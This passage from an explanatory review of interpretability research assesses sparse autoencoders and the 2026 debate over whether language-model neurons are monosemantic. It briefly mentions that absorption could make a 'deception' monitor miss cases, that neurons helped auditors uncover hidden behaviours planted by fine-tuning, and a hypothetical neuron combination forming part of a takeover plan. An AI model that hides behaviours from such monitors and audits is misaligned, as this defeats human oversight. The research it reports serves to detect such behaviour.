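Wang and colleagues then chose latents based on how much turning each one up changed the model's next-word probabilities. This improved steering scores by about 52.5% on average over the best previous selection rule. But among the latents chosen this way, interpretability and steering were no longer correlated, with a tau of about zero.

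This result is awkward for Bricken and colleagues, who wanted the description of when a feature is active to agree with the description of what it does. Being able to describe an SAE's latents easily from the text that activates them seems to be of only limited help in predicting what they do. However, the study compares average scores for whole SAEs, so the two descriptions could still agree for an individual latent.

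### Removing knowledge

Steering can also suppress a concept. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models without removing anything else. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that stand in for such knowledge. To rule out lucky guesses, they used only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

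They looked for latents that were active on hazardous text but rarely on ordinary text. Setting such a latent to zero had no noticeable effect in their case study, so they had to set it to a negative value whenever it became active. This pushes the model away from the concept instead of just removing it.

The baseline was RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on other text. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method could remove a similar amount of knowledge. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve for the method to compete.

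They also tested why it worked by keeping the original latents as triggers but pushing the model in random directions instead of the latents' own. On Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much worse, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The latents in that model may have served mainly to detect hazardous text, and almost any large disturbance might then have been enough to spoil the answer.

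*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argued for a conditional version of the intervention, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) shows that researchers were still developing such methods 18 months later.

### Known and unknown concepts

In all of these tasks, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect, produce or remove. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper accepted at ICML 2026, argue that this explains the poor results. They say SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. An unknown concept can still be a familiar idea. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

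They give two main examples of success: HypotheSAEs, the method for suggesting hypotheses about headlines and speeches, and Anthropic's work on tracing how a model reaches an answer. In the latter, researchers ask, for example, which concepts the model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A linear probe is poorly suited to either task because someone has to supply examples of a concept before training the probe.

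Peng and colleagues also offer reasons why SAEs did worse. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. Prompting works well for steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. Both reasons seem right, but the first is incomplete, because a probe trained on little data can do better with less information if the relevant part remains. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs with scarce data for this reason and did not find the expected benefit.

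Finding faults in datasets tests the distinction well, because the researcher doesn't know beforehand what the fault is. SAEs did well at this task. Besides the question marks that Smith and colleagues noticed, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop, and the human-written ones in a space.

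They also found a latent for ungrammatical text that often did not match the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels were wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, probably because its direction did not come from the faulty labels.

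However, Kantamneni and colleagues then used ordinary probes to find both faults, so SAEs are not the only method that can make such discoveries. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. When they ran the probe for AI-written text over a large collection of other text, it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still had some advantages, because their latents often came with ready-made descriptions and could reveal several independent patterns at once, whereas a probe gives only one.

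SAEs therefore tend to be more useful for unknown concepts than for known ones, with exceptions on both sides. Morise's steering result is a success with known concepts, and ordinary probes can sometimes find unknown ones. Peng and colleagues accept some of this, noting that results on known concepts are improving. They drew the distinction after most of the results were in, so its fit with those results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The distinction is still a sensible guide to where SAEs are worth trying, and it fits Elhage and colleagues' hope of covering features that nobody had thought to look for.

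### What a lost comparison shows

Practitioners can act on a fair comparison without knowing why an SAE lost. If an SAE loses on a particular task, they should use the other method for that task. If SAEs keep losing on varied tasks, they should stop expecting SAEs to be the best general-purpose tool.

The harmful-intent task tests the superposition hypothesis only indirectly. A win for the SAE would follow from the hypothesis only if the SAE finds the model's features, the researchers pick the right latents, and the task depends on only a few of them. A loss means that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which.

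Smith and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for their result. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do worse than simpler methods. The SAE might have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it might have represented accidental clues in the training data as clearly as real signs of harm, so that nothing led the probe to rely on the real signs. They guess that several of these explanations are true. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly suggest that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a linear probe.

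The success of linear probes also supports part of the theory that motivated SAEs, namely that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. A linear probe reads a property off a single direction. If a probe can detect harmful intent almost perfectly this way, even when the intent is disguised in unfamiliar ways, then information about that property is available in the form the theory predicts. This doesn't show whether the model itself uses that direction, or whether it represents more features than it has dimensions.

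A lost comparison is still some evidence against the theory, because the theory gave people a reason to expect SAEs to win. But the same results can be strong evidence against the tool and only weak evidence against the theory, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation starts with a 50% probability for each of two claims, that SAEs are generally better than the baselines and that the superposition hypothesis is true. It assumes that SAEs would lose a given comparison 40% of the time if they were generally better and 90% of the time otherwise. Four independent losses would then multiply the odds of the first claim by (0.4/0.9)⁴, or about 0.04, lowering its probability from 50% to about 4%.

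Suppose SAEs would lose 80% of the time if the superposition hypothesis were true, because so many other things can go wrong, and 90% of the time if it were false. The same four losses would then multiply the hypothesis's odds by (0.8/0.9)⁴, or about 0.62, and lower its probability only from 50% to about 38%.

The four comparisons are not fully independent. All of them used Gemma models and relied at least partly on the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, so a weakness in that collection could have affected them all. The studies by Farrell et al. and Kantamneni et al. each shared at least one author with the DeepMind study. The case against SAEs as a general-purpose tool would be stronger if more of the losses came from SAEs that other groups had trained on other models.

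## Tests of whether the features belong to the model

The comparisons that SAEs lost do not show whether their latents are units the model uses or products of the training method. Several groups have tested this more directly.

### Synthetic features and random components

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

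The tests covered four SAE designs. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs, discussed below, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured about 67% of the variance in the activations. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent whose direction matched with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

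In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, though all four captured about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost all common ones. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% accounted for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of a model's everyday activity while missing most of its features, which is a serious problem for Elhage and colleagues' hope of a complete list.

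The data was constructed to satisfy the superposition hypothesis, so these failures are evidence against the SAEs, not the hypothesis. TopK's success in the easier version also shows that the data contained the information needed to find the features.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, where they compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had random components:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
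- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, which largely settles in advance what each latent responds to.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to recognise something like a text's language or sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

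| SAE | Variance captured | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen latents were also about as easy to describe in words as the fully trained ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the random versions "match" trained SAEs. Their main figures use the frozen decoder for detection and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and neither version does well on both. Across 30 comparisons covering two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

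The soft-frozen constraint also leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, only reduced detection to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. The standard scores evidently do not distinguish well between learned directions and nearly random ones. The paper presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

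### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then scored how well a written description of each latent predicted where it was active.

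A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, yet in many settings sparse autoencoder latents from it scored about as well as those from a trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps explain the high scores. When they fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The random models that scored well had instead received the same list of numbers every time a given word appeared. Random layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find latents for particular words. Such latents are easy to describe, but they reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

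Another measure, the variety of words a latent responds to, did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to more words, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, while in random models they kept responding to one word or a few. SAEs on trained models therefore seem to pick up something learned, but a high interpretability score doesn't show that any particular SAE has done so.

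### Different random seeds

If SAEs find the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

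The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents when trained on Pythia 160M with about 32,000 latents each, and only 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 each. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The latent paired with it in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

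The overlap depended on the design. ReLU SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller ReLU SAEs shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is awkward for researchers who expected to make progress by scaling up.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule was more lenient, comparing only decoder directions.

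The unstable latents mattered much less to the model. They were active less often and tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The individual directions of the unstable latents changed across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Two surveyors can similarly describe the same field using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic features confined to a small number of dimensions, where the SAEs found the right region but not the individual features.

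### Splitting, absorption and larger dictionaries

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lower-case "l". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues point out in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that this need not be a problem, because researchers can still find both latents and use them together.

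Feature absorption is more troublesome. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but the first may not, because the second already encodes that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty is lower when this happens. Suppose the two features have directions of length one at right angles, and each has strength 1 on "lion". Using a separate latent for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under a TopK rule, the single latent takes up one place instead of two. The "starts with L" latent is still useful for other words, so it stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire on "lion".

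Chanin and colleagues found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where a "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short". A latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption also appeared in a toy model with only four features, all at right angles to each other, so it doesn't depend on superposition. In safety monitoring, a latent labelled "deception" could miss some kinds of deception because more specific latents had absorbed them.

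*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary will reach the model's basic units. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved. Some latents improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly repeated information it already had. When the SAE doubled in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one were new.

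Many of the remaining latents combined features that a smaller SAE represented separately. A small SAE might represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, while a larger one has nine, including one for "blue square". The larger SAE is sparser, because each coloured shape needs only one active latent, but its latents are less basic. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers concluded that making SAEs larger was unlikely on its own to produce canonical units, and were unsure whether such units exist. They advised trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

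### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first and second groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every dictionary size.

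This penalizes absorption. If the "starts with L" latent is in the first group and the "lion" latent is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct activations for "lion" without the later latent, so its error would increase if "starts with L" did not fire.

In a toy model with general and specific features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and fewer combined features than other SAEs, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. They were also better at detecting and removing concepts, and their performance often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that other problems with SAEs might be easier to solve than people thought. But they compared their design with other SAEs, so these gains do not overturn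 the results in which linear probes outperformed SAEs.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the synthetic features. That test was a poor match for them, because its features were independent and had no hierarchy to exploit. But they recovered features less well than the other three designs on a separate synthetic benchmark with more structured relationships between features.

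### Mendable and fundamental failures

Absorption and combined features are the clearest examples of failures that a better SAE could fix. Researchers know what causes them, and Matryoshka training reduces both. In the "lion" example, however, minimising the original loss more effectively would not help, because the sparsest exact description does not use the model's features. Matryoshka SAEs do better because they add a second assumption, that general features should come before specific ones. Sparsity alone is therefore the wrong criterion, though it may still be right when combined with another.

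The failure to find rare features looks partly fixable, since TopK recovered several times as many as the other designs. A full solution isn't guaranteed, because dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general. The weak interpretability scores are a measurement fault, which random baselines can expose whatever turns out to be true of SAEs.

Seed dependence is harder to classify. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to build new SAEs that were more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well. But stable latents can still be arbitrary. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that some latents in GPT-2 together represent the days of the week as a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and if no pair of axes has a special role in the model, no list of single directions is the correct one. An SAE that learned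 the same pair every time would be reproducible but no closer to the model's own units.

Such cases count against sparse decomposition into single directions, but how much they matter depends on how common they are. The small effect of unstable latents in GPT-2 suggests that the problem may be limited. That evidence is incomplete, because a combined latent such as "Einstein" could be stable and still not be a basic unit. Researchers could keep much of the theory by treating whole regions of activation space as features, instead of single directions.

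Most of the documented failures therefore require repairs within the framework. Non-uniqueness is the main threat to the wider wave because it casts doubt on the idea that features are a network's basic units. Sharkey sees such problems as contributing to a crisis.

A framework that can be repaired can still lose its leading position if researchers decide that the repairs aren't worth the effort. The Matryoshka paper appeared in March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority. Neel Nanda was an author of both the paper and the announcement, so the team knew of a promising repair when it made that decision.

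## Neuron studies that dispute the superposition hypothesis

Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. If most neurons can be read, the case for training a dictionary is much weaker, even if the SAE's faults can be fixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that most neurons can be read and that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. He labelled the essay a working hypothesis.

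Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now rejects the superposition hypothesis, though he co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced it using an image model. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically, but it explained very few.

### Rereading the image-model examples

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Cammarata now interprets it as detecting a V shape, which a cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner activate it too, and round shapes inhibit it. The label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect those responses, so they are good evidence that the shape matters.

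The claim has since softened. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes Cammarata as writing that this was a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. Head Topics reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. On the revised reading, the neuron's firing still doesn't reveal whether the image contains a cat or a car, which is much of what people meant by calling it polysemantic.

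*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also ran an experiment, which is more informative than the rereadings. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among more specific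 neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, the small versions should instead have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

However, "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement, and an image classifier has much less to represent than a language model. The evidence from image models is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another early classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

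### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still seem to detect several different things. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He takes the idea from a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper he worked on.

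Under superposition, a network puts two things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so one of a neuron's meanings gives almost no clue to the others, whereas under recursive generalization, each new meaning develops from an existing one. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

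A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any meanings, which weakens this explanation. A sceptic would ask how often the same investigators could connect meanings taken from different neurons. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow over training and seen the same pattern everywhere he looked. This is a partial answer, because a link that appears in the order the theory predicts is harder to dismiss than one thought of afterwards.

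### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, drew the most attention. He counts each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with two discouraging results from 2023. The table also includes a fourth figure, his estimate for the model in the OpenAI project, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

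| Result | Model | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 14 (2023) | One-layer model with 512 neurons | A rater's score for the median neuron |
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, with 307,200 neurons | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning |
| Roughly 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job |

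The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects different models, much better tools, and a different standard. The OpenAI project had a language model describe a neuron, then scored how well the description predicted the neuron's activity. The new figures depend on whether a neuron's strong activations seem to have one main theme, which is an easier condition to satisfy. Counting each pole separately also raises the figure, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated functions counts as two successes.

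The two GPT-2 XL figures come closest to a fair comparison because they concern the same model. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from better tools or a looser standard. *I Can See Everything* likewise concludes that there was no like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%, though it still considers the essay an important update.

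According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata partly agrees, saying that the share depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He had removed the overall figure from a draft but put it back because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. He thinks the number of meanings a neuron has matters less than why those meanings share it.

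That reply lets Cammarata accept many neurons with three related meanings without giving up his main claim, because such neurons aren't evidence for superposition. It is less useful in practice, because someone who wants to monitor a model for one of those meanings still has to distinguish it from the other two.

Enthusiasm was greatest outside interpretability research. *I Can See Everything* quotes one OpenAI employee who thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. It also quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff outside interpretability celebrating while interpretability researchers called the essay fine. Those researchers included Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on training an SAE on GPT-4. Even the hopeful essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* grants that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about neurons and wrong about what follows.

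### Switching off the weak neurons

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata among its authors. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts.

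For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If models relied on weak activity spread across many neurons, zeroing more than nine-tenths of them should have raised the loss much more.

This makes neurons easier to study, but it tests superposition only indirectly. Rare features have always been part of the hypothesis. A neuron shared by ten unrelated rare features would also be inactive most of the time, and zeroing it at those times would do no harm.

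The paper's work on what neurons do is more relevant. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a given neuron to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped that neuron's activity into "modes" with distinct functions. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their claim of "most" is also more cautious than 90%, though the model and counting method differ.

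AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions were good enough to predict its behaviour:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test. A description such as "ships" would probably pass it for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic.
- A language model estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of a silenced neuron's real activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is harder, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when.
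- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It was the group's first post there and had drawn no comments on the day it appeared. The group allowed each model a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it needed per token.

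In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
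| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also qualified the original 7.8% figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left that one alone. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still small.

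Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not apply to it because its choice of expert depends much less on the token.

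The rising number of neurons complicates Elhage and colleagues' hope of making claims about everything a model represents. Nanda similarly worries that researchers may understand part of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In an example Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A single token can involve up to 286,000 neurons, so researchers would have a great many combinations to rule out.

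Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to interpret. In passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he says that their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, and he compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece narrows down where the others can go. The falling share of neurons per token fits the claim about narrower neurons, but nobody has yet interpreted enough of a large language model to test the jigsaw comparison.

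### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship programme examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Most earlier work had instead labelled a neuron by the text that activates it.

One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

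Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same direction to the model's running total, scaled by how strongly it fires. A neuron that represented two unrelated concepts should therefore push the model towards both, even when only one is relevant. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

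This is some of the best evidence against arbitrary packing, partly because it comes from outside Goodfire. But it depends on the J-lens, a method of estimating which concepts are active in a model partway through its processing. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some parts of the text corrupts the J-lens's averages, and introduced a version that filters out spurious words. If the lens misses a neuron's second concept, the neuron will appear to represent fewer concepts than it does.

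The John neuron is polysemantic when judged by its input but has one simple function when judged by its output. Neither description is wrong, but a researcher who starts defining a neuron's meaning by its output instead of its input will find far more neurons with a single meaning, even though the network hasn't changed.

In practical tests, neurons had some of the same limitations as SAEs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. Neurons also have the advantage of being available without any extra training.

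### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the model. Neurons add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its residual stream is only a few thousand numbers long. If most of those neurons stand for different things, the stream has to hold them in superposition, unless their outputs are mostly combinations of a much smaller set of shared features.

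Many SAEs, including those Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, work on the residual stream. The neuron studies therefore weaken Bricken and colleagues' original reason for using SAEs more than they weaken the case for every later use. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two ideas are distinct, but it also quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that the best validation of their toy models was how well the predictions fitted observations of polysemanticity. If those observations were misleading, the theory loses much of its support but is not refuted.

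Other evidence was mixed before Cammarata wrote. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven language models for more than 100 features. It found features in superposition in early layers, but neurons apparently dedicated to a single feature in middle layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192, and the smaller layer reproduced the larger one's output with an error of about 8%. This shows that a narrow layer can approximate a much wider one on natural language, as the theory requires, although a layer trained to imitate another may not be typical of those in ordinary models.

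Beyond polysemantic neurons, researchers have used the theory to explain why larger models perform predictably better and why tiny changes to an input can fool a network, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Texts from late 2026 disagreed about its status. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still taught it in October as the standard account, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) called it a hypothesis that nobody had established for large language models. The latter adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the successes of SAEs did not prove the theory.

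### Goodfire's interest in the result

Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. As an interpretability company, it benefits if investors and customers believe that people can understand neural networks. Its staff wrote both the essay and the companion paper, and academics quoted by Head Topics pointed out that the essay had not been peer-reviewed.

There are reasons not to dismiss the work on these grounds. Cammarata is arguing against papers that established his reputation, and the results that outsiders have checked, or studied with a different method, have partly held up. inneratom-ai found that neurons are sparse in many models, though less sparse than the headline figure implies, and Shone and Dunlap found little sign of arbitrary mixtures. The 90% estimate has less support. On 28 November, inneratom-ai was still only planning a study to test it.

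Goodfire has not stuck to one account of networks, either. Another of its 2026 pieces, *the world inside neural networks*, called the evidence for curved structures in activation space "abundant and undeniable", citing circles for the days of the week and smooth curves for years in history. The two accounts may be compatible, since each neuron could cover one stretch of a curve. But the company promoted both within a year, and researchers would study neurons under one and curves under the other.

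### Replacement by an older idea

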